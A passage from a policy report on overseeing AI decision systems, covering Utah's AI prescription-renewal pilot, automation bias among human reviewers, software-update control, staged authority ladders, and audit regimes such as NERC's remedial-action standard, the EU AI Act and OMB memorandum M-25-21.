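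Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure before it moves to the next stage, including how often doctors agree with the system, but it sets no numerical targets. Later Utah pilots do have targets. The Utah Department of Commerce gives them for Legion, whose system renews psychiatric prescriptions, and the office's FAQ gives them for pilots that start new treatments, such as Nolla's acne prescriptions. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the patient numbers for Nolla.

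| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before sending | First 250 | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Agreement needed to move up | No figure | Over 98% | At least 95%, and no missed hard stops |
| Review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Random sample each month | At least 10% a month |

A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, in which the system must not prescribe by itself. Nolla's rule is the best designed of the three because it allows some ordinary disagreement but no dangerous errors of a known kind. Its lower agreement rate is also easier to defend for acne creams than for heart drugs.

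### Per patient or per drug class

Sources differ on what Doctronic's figure of 250 refers to. In the signed agreement, it is the number of patients across the whole pilot. But Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing a January Politico report, and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* both give it as 250 prescriptions in each drug class.

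The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since explained that it changed the contract. Originally, the pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and still needs the office's approval. The office describes the original threshold in prescriptions, but the signed agreement sets it in patients. The two counts can differ considerably because many patients take several drugs.

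The change makes the test much more demanding. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, so if the groups follow those classes, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group can move up. The change also prevents the system from using a good record with vitamins and allergy pills to gain authority over blood thinners.

### Five months of results

In May 2026 the state published results for the first five months, all from phase one. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The system passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, which doctors thought appropriate in 69% of those cases and overcautious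 in 31%. Doctors therefore agreed with the system in about 85% of all cases.

Out of every 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor approved 91. A second doctor reviewed only the nine that the first had questioned and approved six of them, so at least one doctor approved 97%. This procedure could only raise the figure, because nobody asked for a second opinion on the renewals that the first doctor had approved. If second doctors had reviewed all 100 and been exactly as strict as the first, they would also have questioned about six that the first had approved, and both doctors would have approved only about 85.

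On the same assumption, two doctors would agree with each other about 88% of the time, slightly less often than the first doctor agreed with the system. This is consistent with the State of Utah's presentation to the medical licensing board, *Healthcare AI*, which reported that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with one another. This suggests that Legion's 98% threshold may be hard for any system to reach if its reviewers are independent and careful. Doctronic would have missed it at either 91% or 97%.

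Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing. The company had an interest in the result because it charged $4 per renewal at launch and needs a doctor's time for each renewal until it leaves phase one. The state has started an independent evaluation, but the May figures do not come from it.

### Criticism and the state's response

Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Utah's medical licensing board was not consulted before the launch, and that its head said he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the programme. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because the doctor has to check for side effects and new interactions and make sure the drug still works. According to Perrone, the five people overseeing the pilot were AI specialists, and none was a doctor.

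The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if the system missed its safety benchmarks. Doctors would stop reviewing renewals before they were issued only after the system had proved consistently safe. They would then review renewals soon after the system issued them, and later a random sample. But the department did not specify in the letter what results would count as safe.

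A commentary in a medical journal, summarised in Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), also objected that there was little evidence of the system's performance before launch, that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability, and that the state had not planned an independent evaluation. Automatic renewals could also remove an occasion for preventive care, since doctors often use an expiring prescription to get a patient to come in for a check-up.

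The objection about earlier evidence is particularly strong. Doctronic's proposal cited a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases. But treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone who has taken a drug for years should keep taking it. The study therefore gave some evidence of the system's general medical capability, but very little about how well it would handle renewals.

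The state has since acted on several of these points by starting the evaluation, setting up a working group with the board, and asking for clearer terms on liability. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic itself rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone might exploit by deliberately misleading the system. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) had promised to track whether patients took their medicines more reliably, but the office had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

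Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in phase one. This counts in the state's favour, because a timetable would have moved the system to the next phase long before. The first term ran until October 2026, and it is unclear whether the office extended it. On 5 October the office announced three more clinical pilots, including Nolla's, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Nolla met the licensing board before receiving approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee its reviews.

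### What 250 cases can reveal

A sample of 250 is large enough to show that a system is often wrong. The table gives the chance that the sample contains at least one error, which is also the chance of finding one if reviewers miss none. The last column covers both phases in which doctors review every case.

| True error rate | At least one error in 250 cases | At least one error in 1,250 cases |
|---|---|---|
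| 1 in 20 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 12% |

A numerical threshold also works reasonably well for common errors. A system that doctors would agree with 99% of the time in the long run has about an 89% chance of exceeding 98% agreement on 250 cases. If the long-run rate is 97%, the chance is only 13%.

Dangerous errors are likely to be much rarer. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 renewals, the system wrongly renews a blood thinner for a patient who has just started a drug that makes bleeding more likely. Most samples of 250 renewals would contain no such case, and by the rule of three, even a sample with no errors leaves an error rate of up to 1.2% plausible. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a pilot with 100,000 renewals a year would make about 100 such mistakes annually.

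Counting by drug group helps because, if blood thinners make up 3% of renewals, a sample of 250 from the whole list would include only seven or eight of them. A sample of 250 from their own group is far better, but the agreement puts aspirin in the same group as the powerful blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, so most of the 250 could be aspirin. An agency could require a minimum number of cases for each high-risk drug, or test the system on invented patients with the combinations it must catch.

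### Agreement and correctness

Even a large sample of agreements shows only that a reviewer accepted the system's decisions. In Utah, doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a herbal supplement that interacts with the patient's drug, it might wrongly recommend the renewal and the doctor might approve it for the same reason. The case would still count as an agreement.

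Automation bias makes the problem worse. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten scans were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the suggestions for the other 40, 12 were deliberately wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct grade.

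| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right. The experiment probably exaggerates how many errors would get through in practice, because a wrong grade does not always change a patient's treatment and radiologists may take less care in a study than with real patients. But almost a third of the test suggestions were wrong, so these radiologists had more reason to stay alert than a control-room operator whose system is nearly always right.

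The same thing happens outside medicine. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed events it did not flag, and did worse on the monitoring task than people without it. They also followed its wrong recommendations even when other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted them.

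However, reviewers do not always defer. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child abuse hotline where a software fault caused some risk scores to be displayed incorrectly. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had their own information about each call. A doctor who sees only what the AI system collected would find it harder to recognize a wrong recommendation.

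If a system gains authority when reviewers agree with it often enough, careless review can help it qualify. Suppose 2% of a system's recommendations are wrong, and reviewers also question 1% of the correct ones. If they catch every error, agreement is 97% and the system fails a 98% threshold. If they miss four errors in five, agreement is 98.6% and it passes. The system is equally accurate in both cases, but it gains authority only when its reviewers are less able to supervise it.

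One remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's. This takes longer, so an agency might do it for a random tenth of cases and compare the agreement rate there with the rate in the rest. A large gap would suggest that reviewers are deferring to the system.

An agency can also test its reviewers by planting errors. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags to see whether screeners notice them. Suppose an agency plants 40 wrong recommendations among real ones, blocks them from taking effect, and finds that reviewers catch 24. The reviewers are catching about 60% of errors, so if they also find three genuine ones, the true number is probably about five. Planted errors are usually easier to design than genuine ones are to foresee, so the real detection rate may be lower. But an agency that has never measured this rate should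 not treat a reviewer's approval as evidence that a decision was right.

### New versions

A system's record comes from one version of its software, and developers often change their software. A change that makes the system less cautious requires a new test. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found some of its referrals overcautious. Those referrals made up nearly 9% of all requests. If a new version approved them all, renewals would rise from 72% to about 81% of requests, and about one in nine renewals would be of a kind that the tested version never approved.

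Doctronic's agreement allows for regular updates and mentions feeding clinical outcomes back into the system's training. But its three phases are based on the number of patients since the start of the pilot, with no provision for restarting the count after an update. TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello, a health-policy scholar at Stanford, has warned that vendors may be able to change a tool significantly after adoption with less scrutiny than it first received.

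An agency could make every new version of a system start again at the lowest level of authority. That would be safe, but it would give developers good reason to delay updates, even those that fixed dangerous faults. Letting each version inherit the authority of the last is also impractical, because after a few updates that authority would be based on the performance record of a program that no longer existed.

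The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a workable middle course. Its final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices, published in December 2024, lets a developer submit planned changes for approval along with the original device. The plan has three parts:

- A description of the changes the developer intends to make.
- A protocol for making them, covering the data, the retraining, the tests each version must pass and the way it will reach users.
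- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and of how the developer will control the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. A significant change outside the plan normally needs a new application. The plan is in effect an expansion condition for software updates, since the regulator agrees to the test before anyone knows the result.

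The Utah pilot does not use such a plan, and the FDA told Politico that the programme fell outside its remit. A plan for the pilot could allow Doctronic to retrain the system on new cases and update its list of drug interactions, but not to add drugs or refer fewer patients to doctors. Every new version would have to catch all the dangerous cases that the old one caught in a fixed set of test patients. It would then run in shadow mode for two weeks, and doctors would review its first 100 renewals before they were issued. If it failed at any point, the old version would stay in use.

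Shadow mode is especially efficient here because reviewers need to check only the cases where the two versions differ. Suppose they give the same answer to 9,880 of 10,000 requests, leaving 120 for doctors to review. If the new version is right in 75 of those and the old one in 45, the new version is better by 30 cases in 10,000, and chance alone would rarely produce such an uneven split. The method cannot find errors that both versions make, but the agency already accepted those errors, whether or not it knew about them, when it authorised the old version.

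Change control plans have weaknesses. A developer that tests every version on the same patients will learn to pass that test, so the agency needs to replace some of those patients regularly. A developer that builds on another company's language model may have little control over when that model changes. Its plan should require a fixed version of the model, or treat the system as new whenever the model changes.

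### Two sample ladders

The two ladders below are illustrations with invented numbers, and no grid operator or health agency uses them. In each, an outside engineer or epidemiologist judges the results, and the agency's head has to sign before the system gains more authority. Withdrawal triggers would apply at every step.

The first is for the 20-megawatt battery.

| Level of authority | Sample | Condition for moving up |
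|---|---|---|
| None (shadow mode) | 90 days, plus 300 simulated storms and equipment failures | No proposal outside its limits and no simulated overload |
| Acts after approval, up to 5 megawatts | 60 days, with planted errors among the proposals | Operators catch at least 90% of planted errors and find no dangerous genuine ones |
| Acts alone, up to 5 megawatts | 346 days, half under the controller and half under the existing rule, chosen at random | Costs are lower at 95% confidence, no overload occurs, and the controller has run on at least 30 days of extreme weather |
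| Acts alone, up to 20 megawatts | Continuous monitoring | Top step, with renewal each year |

The 346 days come from a standard formula for the number of days needed under each rule:

n = 2 × ((1.64 + 0.84) × s / d)²

Here d is the daily saving the agency hopes to detect and s is the standard deviation of daily costs. The 1.64 gives 95% confidence that the saving is real, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting it. If the controller saves $400 a day and costs vary by $1,500, each rule needs 173 days. If it saves only $200 a day, each rule needs 692 days, and the trial takes almost four years. A grid operator could reasonably decide that such a small saving does not justify the trial.

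The second ladder is for a system that divides a region's daily tests among clinics.

| Level of authority | Sample | Condition for moving up |
|---|---|---|
| None (shadow mode) | 8 weeks | Every plan keeps to the limits, even on days when data arrive late |
| Acts after approval | 8 weeks, with officials writing their own plan first in two of them | Officials find no dangerous plan, and approve about as many plans in those two weeks as in the others |
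| Acts alone, moving up to 5% of a clinic's tests | 12 weeks in 20 districts, with the system or the current rule chosen at random for each district each week | The system finds more infections per 1,000 tests at 95% confidence, and every district keeps a reserve of randomly assigned tests |
| Acts alone, moving up to 10% of a clinic's tests | Continuous monitoring | Top step, with renewal every two weeks |

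The trial in the third step covers 240 district-weeks, but infections cross district borders, so it provides less information than 240 separate trials would. The reserve of random tests serves the same purpose as Eva's.

Reaching the highest level of authority takes at least 28 weeks, by which time an epidemic may be over, so a health agency would have to start with flu in an ordinary winter. That would show whether the software, the data and the officials work well together, but it would be weak evidence of how the system would handle a new disease. When a new disease appeared, the system should return to acting only after officials approve. They would then have to check its plans during an emergency, but they would have practised doing so.

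## Audits and the laws that require them

In both sample ladders, an outside expert decides whether a trial went well enough for a system to gain authority. Because that authority may last for years after a trial of only weeks or months, someone who does not run the system needs to keep checking that it still works and that its operators would notice if it stopped working.

### Audits, monitoring and testing

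Testing before deployment can prevent harm because the system has no power yet, but the tests cover only the conditions the testers thought of. Monitoring is the continuous measurement of a system in use, normally by its operator. In an audit, an outsider periodically examines the system, its records and its monitoring.

Suppose the battery's frequency meter sticks at 60 hertz after engineers have tested it, so the monitoring software detects nothing wrong. An auditor who compares the battery's records with a neighbouring utility's will find that the real frequency changed throughout the day while the battery's readings stayed at 60. But if audits are annual, the meter will have been stuck for an average of six months before the auditor discovers it, so audits cannot replace monitoring.

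Regulators already separate continuous monitoring from audits in cybersecurity. New York's draft rules for utilities put monitoring in one section and audits by the state and by third parties in two others, according to Hodgson Russ' *New York Public Service Commission Takes Steps to Protect Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2025).

### What an auditor needs

An auditor of delegated decisions needs four things:

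- a log of inputs, outputs, human overrides and software versions
- the right to rerun past decisions
- access to near misses
- independence from both the vendor and the operator

The log should hold the data as the system received them, because later corrections to the data can make a reasonable decision look foolish. It should also include actions that the system proposed but a limit blocked. Such a log needs little storage. A battery controller that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, and at 10 kilobytes per decision, the records would fill about one gigabyte.

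Even a detailed log can miss what people do outside the software. If an operator telephones a power station to undo an order, the log will show the order but not the call. A company that keeps the only copy of the log can also edit it after an accident, which it could not do if the regulator received a copy every day.

An auditor cannot read all 105,120 decisions, and a random sample will usually miss rare faults. The auditor should therefore read every override, every blocked action and every decision from days of extreme weather. A random sample is still useful for estimating how often ordinary decisions go wrong.

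The auditor reruns a decision by giving the same version of the software the same data and checking whether it produces the same action. If it doesn't, either the log is wrong or something outside the log affected the result. She can also change one input at a time. For example, if a system sent few tests to one district, she could raise that district's reported cases until the system sent more, and note how large an increase that took.

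An auditor can't rerun a decision if the vendor has deleted the old version, or if the system learns continuously and nobody saved its state. Large language models are also hard to check this way, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. When a system makes random choices, the auditor has to repeat the decision many times. If the log records a 10% chance that a clinic gets extra tests, but the clinic gets them in 400 of 1,000 reruns, either the log is wrong or the rerun version is not the one that made the original decision.

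A near miss is an event in which a safeguard, a person or luck prevented harm. If a controller sends a dangerous command once a month and the local limit fails to block one in 200, harm will occur about once in 17 years. An annual audit will therefore probably find no harm, but it will find about twelve blocked commands.

Operators can report fewer near misses by defining them narrowly. Staff may also stop reporting them if managers punish the people involved, and the falling count will then look like an improvement. Automatic records of blocked commands are harder to suppress, but they do not capture cases where only luck prevented harm.

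An auditor whom the operator hires and can dismiss has a financial motive to be lenient, so it would be better for the regulator to choose the auditor and the operator to pay. An independent auditor also needs expertise, because if she has to ask the vendor's engineers to explain every result, she will tend to see the system as they do.

### The rules for remedial action schemes

The power industry already has a regime of this kind for remedial action schemes, which disconnect generators or customers automatically. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (standard PRC-012-2, 2023) assigns duties to the owners of these schemes, to reliability coordinators, and to planning coordinators, which study how a region's grid would perform under future conditions.

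Before a new scheme enters service, its owner must send the reliability coordinator a description of the conditions the scheme detects, the actions it takes, the studies behind the design, and what would happen if a component failed or the scheme acted by mistake. The coordinator has four months to review it, unless the two agree on another schedule. If the coordinator finds a reliability problem, the owner must solve it before switching the scheme on, and the coordinator has the final decision. The same procedure applies when an owner wants to change what a scheme does or retire it.

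NERC chose the reliability coordinator because it sees the widest area of the grid, including neighbouring regions, so it can spot schemes that might interfere with each other. It is also less likely than the other companies involved to have a stake in a particular scheme. NERC recommends a panel with expertise in planning, operations, protection, telecommunications and equipment, because a scheme can create risks that its owner doesn't notice.

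Lighter rules apply to "limited impact" schemes. A scheme qualifies if it cannot cause or contribute to cascading failures, instability or voltage collapse, either by acting when it should not or by failing to act when it should. For example, a scheme that cuts some generation to relieve a single overloaded line could qualify if the damage from its failure would stay local. The owner proposes this status, and the coordinator decides whether to grant it.

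Other schemes must meet two further tests. If one component malfunctions and triggers the scheme by mistake, the grid must stay stable and within its limits. If one component fails when the scheme is needed, the grid must still perform as well as the rules require for that event. Owners often meet the second test by installing duplicate equipment, or by setting the scheme to disconnect more than necessary so that a partial failure still disconnects enough. NERC exempts limited-impact schemes from both tests because the added complexity would bring little benefit.

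| Duty | Who does it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Review a new, changed or retiring scheme | Reliability coordinator | Four months |
| Re-evaluate every scheme | Planning coordinator | At least every five years |
| Analyse each operation or failure to operate | Owner | 120 days |
| Write a corrective plan for a deficiency | Owner | Six months |
| Carry out a functional test | Owner | At least every six years, or twelve for limited-impact schemes |
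| Update the database of schemes | Reliability coordinator | Every twelve months |

The five-yearly evaluation is necessary because the grid around a scheme changes. Suppose engineers design a scheme to disconnect a district that uses 80 megawatts, and a data centre then opens there. The scheme would now disconnect 200 megawatts, which could cause a new problem even though it works as designed. The planning coordinator also checks whether the scheme interferes with others and whether a limited-impact scheme still qualifies as one.

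After every operation, the owner must find out whether the right conditions triggered the scheme and whether it responded as designed, solved the problem, and had any unintended effects. The owner must do the same analysis if the scheme fails to operate when expected. This second requirement is a good rule for AI systems too, because a system that misses an emergency may have nothing unusual in its own records.

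If the owner finds a deficiency, it must write a corrective action plan with a timetable, carry it out, and tell the coordinator about any changes. The functional test checks that the scheme detects conditions and takes the correct action in time. The owner may test the scheme in segments, and a segment that operates correctly in a real event can count as tested. Some regions used to test more often, every year or two. NERC describes the current, longer intervals as a compromise between the cost of testing and the danger of a hidden fault.

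### Weak points in the standard

The owner analyzes its own failures and carries out the functional tests. It must send an analysis to the reliability coordinator only if it finds a deficiency, so if it wrongly finds none, the coordinator may never see the analysis. Under the definition used here, the coordinator's review and the planning evaluation are close to audits, but the owner's analyses and tests are not. NERC and its regional bodies do audit compliance with the standard, and owners must keep their evidence since the last such audit, so an auditor could find a bad analysis later.

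The time limits are also generous. An owner may take 120 days to analyse a failure and then six months to write a plan, so about ten months can pass before a plan exists. The standard sets no fixed deadline for completing repairs and does not automatically take the scheme out of service in the meantime. Grid operators can restrict how they run the grid until the owner fixes the fault, which gives the owner a reason to hurry. These time limits may be acceptable for equipment that acts rarely, but they would be far too long for a controller that repeats its mistake every five minutes.

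Even this much took a long time. NERC's board adopted the first version in February 2005. Henneberg and Erwin report in *PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes* that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees reliability rules for the American grid, called the early standards on reviewing schemes "fill in the blank". FERC also objected that they gave duties to the wrong regional bodies. It ruled the standards unenforceable but approved some duties for owners.

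FERC approved the present standard, PRC-012-2, on 20 September 2017, and the approval took effect on 27 November (FERC, *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard*, 2017). NERC's *Implementation Plan for PRC-012-2* gave companies at least three years to prepare. By that timetable the standard came into force on 1 January 2021, nearly sixteen years after the first version. Governments that want audits of AI systems should not expect to write an enforceable rule in a few months, particularly if they leave it unclear who must do what.

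### Applying the standard to systems that learn

For AI, the most useful part of the standard is that it classifies schemes by the consequences of failure. A scheme gets lighter treatment if its failure would do little damage, however simple or complex its technology. An agency could treat AI systems the same way, but it would have to count identical systems together. Before the standard, the western region's definition of a minor scheme excluded any whose failure could cause the loss of 1,000 megawatts of generation or 300 megawatts of load. A 20-megawatt battery is far below both limits, but a hundred of them running the same software could exceed them together, so they should not get lighter treatment just because each would qualify alone.

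The independent review, the check for interference with other equipment and the analysis of failures to act also carry over well, but exhaustive testing does not. NERC's definition, as FERC gives it, covers schemes that detect "predetermined" conditions, and engineers can often test all of them. In one of the standard's examples, a power station sends its output over two lines, and the scheme reduces that output if either line fails. Each line is either working or out of service, so there are four combinations. If someone connects new customers partway along one line, the scheme has to monitor three lines, which have eight combinations. When a scheme's logic depends on a measured quantity, such as the flow on a line, its response changes only at known thresholds, so engineers can test just above and just below each one.

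If a learned controller uses 50 measurements as inputs, and each can have only ten values, there are 10⁵⁰ possible combinations. A computer testing a billion per second could not cover a noticeable fraction of them in the lifetime of the universe. Engineers also can't assume that the controller behaves similarly between two tested points, because they did not choose its thresholds. They can still exhaustively test a simple limit around it, such as the cap on the battery's output, so the auditor should spend most of her effort on the limit and test the controller by sampling.

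Fixed schemes are not perfectly predictable either, because exhaustive tests can show that a scheme sends the right signal in every case, but not that the grid will respond as the design studies assumed. When something goes wrong, however, engineers can compare the scheme's behaviour with its written logic to answer one of the owner's four questions, whether the scheme responded as designed. For a learned controller, this question often has no clear answer, because nobody specified what it should do in that exact situation. An agency would have to compare the controller's action with that of the fallback, or with what an expert would have done.

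Another difficulty is that the standard does not require a new review for every update. Owners need one if they change the conditions a scheme monitors, the scheme's actions or its level of duplication, replace hardware with something that works differently, or change the logic beyond correcting errors. They do not need one to change a threshold, so an owner could lower the combined flow at which a scheme becomes ready to act from 500 megawatts to 450 without asking for approval.

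Retraining a neural network changes thousands or millions of numbers at once. Those numbers are the network's logic, so treating them as settings, like thresholds, would let an owner replace the whole controller without a review. The exception for correcting errors is just as risky. An engineer can correct one rule in a fixed scheme without changing the others, but retraining to fix one mistake can alter decisions elsewhere, as Eva's designers found with gradient boosting.

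Reviewing every retrained version would not work either. If an owner retrained its controller monthly and each review took four months, about four versions would be under review at any time. It would be more practical for a regulator to approve a plan for changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices. Mondaq (2026), in a legal analysis of AI at power stations, says that companies that update models frequently may also find it hard to meet the rules on controlling changes in NERC's cybersecurity standards.

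Finally, a remedial action scheme acts so rarely that its owner can study every operation, but no company could write a separate analysis of 105,120 battery decisions. A company could analyse every blocked command, every override and every time the fallback took over, along with a random sample of the rest, and it would need to do so within days. Evaluations should also happen more often than every five years, perhaps every year or with each major new version, whichever comes first.

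### What state regulators have asked for

American utility regulators are at a much earlier stage and mostly trying to find out what AI utilities use. According to Mondaq, no state utility commission had issued guidance on AI in utility operations by August 2026, and only Arizona had opened a formal inquiry.

Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opened that inquiry on 24 March 2026. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026) asks electric and gas utilities and the larger water companies to describe how they use AI, including in forecasting, storm response and equipment purchasing. The announcement is largely about efficiency and benefits to customers. It promises a workshop by the end of the year, and Mondaq expected it to take place in October. The commissioner requested the information but set no penalty for withholding it.

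New York went further on 17 September, when its Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year. The first reports are due after 60 days, in mid-November. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* reports that the commission wants to know what utilities use AI for and which kind they use, such as machine learning or generative AI. Known uses include inspecting facilities, modelling outages and serving customers. Rory Christian, the commission's chairman, said that some of these might bring net benefits but also carried risks. Dennis DiBari of the state's Department of Public Service said that the failure or misconfiguration of AI in critical infrastructure was a new category of risk. The commission plans to use the reports to decide what further regulation is needed.

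New York's review of utility AI use is an inventory rather than an audit, because the utilities write the reports about themselves, although *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) calls it an audit. An entry might show that a utility uses machine learning to predict outages and that a dispatcher sees the predictions. An auditor would also want to know things that even a complete list of systems would not show, such as how often the predictions were wrong, how often the dispatcher overruled them, whether the dispatcher was right to do so, and which version of the system was running at the time.

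Inventories are still a sensible first step, because a regulator cannot audit a system it doesn't know exists. They would be more useful if each entry gave the system's level of authority, its limits and its fallback. The regulator could then send auditors to programs that switch power lines rather than to chatbots that answer billing questions. Reports every six months would also show when a system moved from advice to control, which a utility might otherwise not disclose.

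In October, Connecticut Attorney General William Tong and Consumer Counsel Claire Coleman petitioned the state's Public Utilities Regulatory Authority to investigate utilities' use of AI, arguing that its extent is not public. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* reports that they want details of each AI system, its level of human oversight, the protocols that govern it and the outside vendors involved. Keller (2026), in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, says the review would cover electric, gas and water systems and that the petition cites statements by Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools. The petition itself does not oblige the utilities to do anything. Even if the authority grants it in full, the result will be a better inventory of AI systems, and it would take another order to give outsiders access to logs and the right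 to rerun decisions.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union imposes more detailed duties, but they do not yet apply to grids. The EU AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

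It is not always obvious which systems qualify. A program that decides when to shed load probably does. One that charges a battery when electricity is cheap is debatable, because its purpose is economic but its failure might endanger people. A company that wants to avoid the duties has a reason to describe its system as a cost-saving tool.

The Act separates providers, which develop a system or put their name on it, from deployers, which use it. The 2024 text gives them these duties, among others:

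- A high-risk system must automatically record events throughout its life. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law requires something different.
- People with suitable training and authority must oversee the system. They must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it, and the provider has to design it so that they can stay aware of automation bias.
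- If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use without undue delay.
- A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

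The minimum period for keeping logs is too short for an annual audit. An auditor who arrived in January could find that the company had lawfully deleted all its logs from before July. NERC's rule is better in this respect, because the owner of a remedial action scheme must keep its evidence dating back to the last audit.

The two-day limit may also apply less often than it appears to. A twelve-hour blackout is serious, but a company could argue that the limit does not cover it because it was reversible. The ordinary limits would still apply if the blackout killed or seriously injured people or badly damaged property. For an auditor, the bigger omission is that near misses do not count as serious incidents. Providers have to monitor their systems after sale, and good monitoring would record near misses, but the incident rule does not require providers to report them to the regulator.

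The Act does not require an independent audit of these systems before use. For critical infrastructure, the provider checks its own compliance and signs a declaration. Market surveillance authorities can examine the system later and demand its documentation and data, but they can obtain source code only if they need it and other methods have proved insufficient. The Act therefore makes much of the material an auditor would need available to officials, but it does not require anyone to examine that material at regular intervals.

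Article 27 of the EU AI Act, in its 2024 text, requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they use many high-risk AI systems. It exempts systems used in critical infrastructure, so a grid operator does not have to do this assessment before it lets a system choose which districts lose power. Discrimination and data-protection law still apply.

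In public health, the Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess the health risk posed by a person entering a member state, so a new version of Greece's border-testing system would probably be high-risk. It would also need the fundamental-rights assessment, since the exemption covers only critical infrastructure. A system that divides tests among clinics does not assess individuals and does not clearly fall into any of the Act's categories, even though a bad allocation could hide an outbreak.

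### The American memorandum on high-impact AI

The United States has no comparable general law, but it has rules for the government's own AI. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI in safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure is high-impact.

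It binds federal agencies, including the CDC and the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the high-voltage grid in the Pacific Northwest. Private utilities, state health departments and independent system operators are outside its scope. For each high-impact use, an agency has to:

- test the system before deployment
- complete an impact assessment, including a review by someone independent of the system's development
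- monitor performance and harmful effects
- train the people who use the system
- provide suitable human oversight and a way to intervene
- give affected people a route to human review or appeal where appropriate
- seek feedback from users and the public

Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place. If a system does not comply, the agency must stop using it until it does. In principle this is a strong sanction, and more definite than anything in the remedial action standard.

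An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer has to justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB, review it every year and publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots can also be exempt under certain conditions. There are good reasons for both exceptions. During an epidemic, three months of testing might lead to more deaths than a flawed forecast would. But new systems are most likely to need checking during a pilot, and agencies are most likely to find the rules an obstacle in an emergency. An agency that expects to need a waiver in an epidemic could write the conditions for it in an ordinary year, when it has time to consider them.

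Compliance is difficult to judge from outside because the public record consists mainly of agencies' own plans, inventories and waiver summaries, and agencies do not have to publish their impact assessments. An inventory can record that an agency has tested a system without showing what the test was or how well the system did. The independent reviewer may also work for the same agency, and even one who had no part in building the system may be reluctant to stop a project that the agency's leaders want. Agencies' statements of compliance are therefore weaker evidence than an outside audit would be, though these gaps do not show that agencies have broken the rules.

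### Who answers for a wrong action

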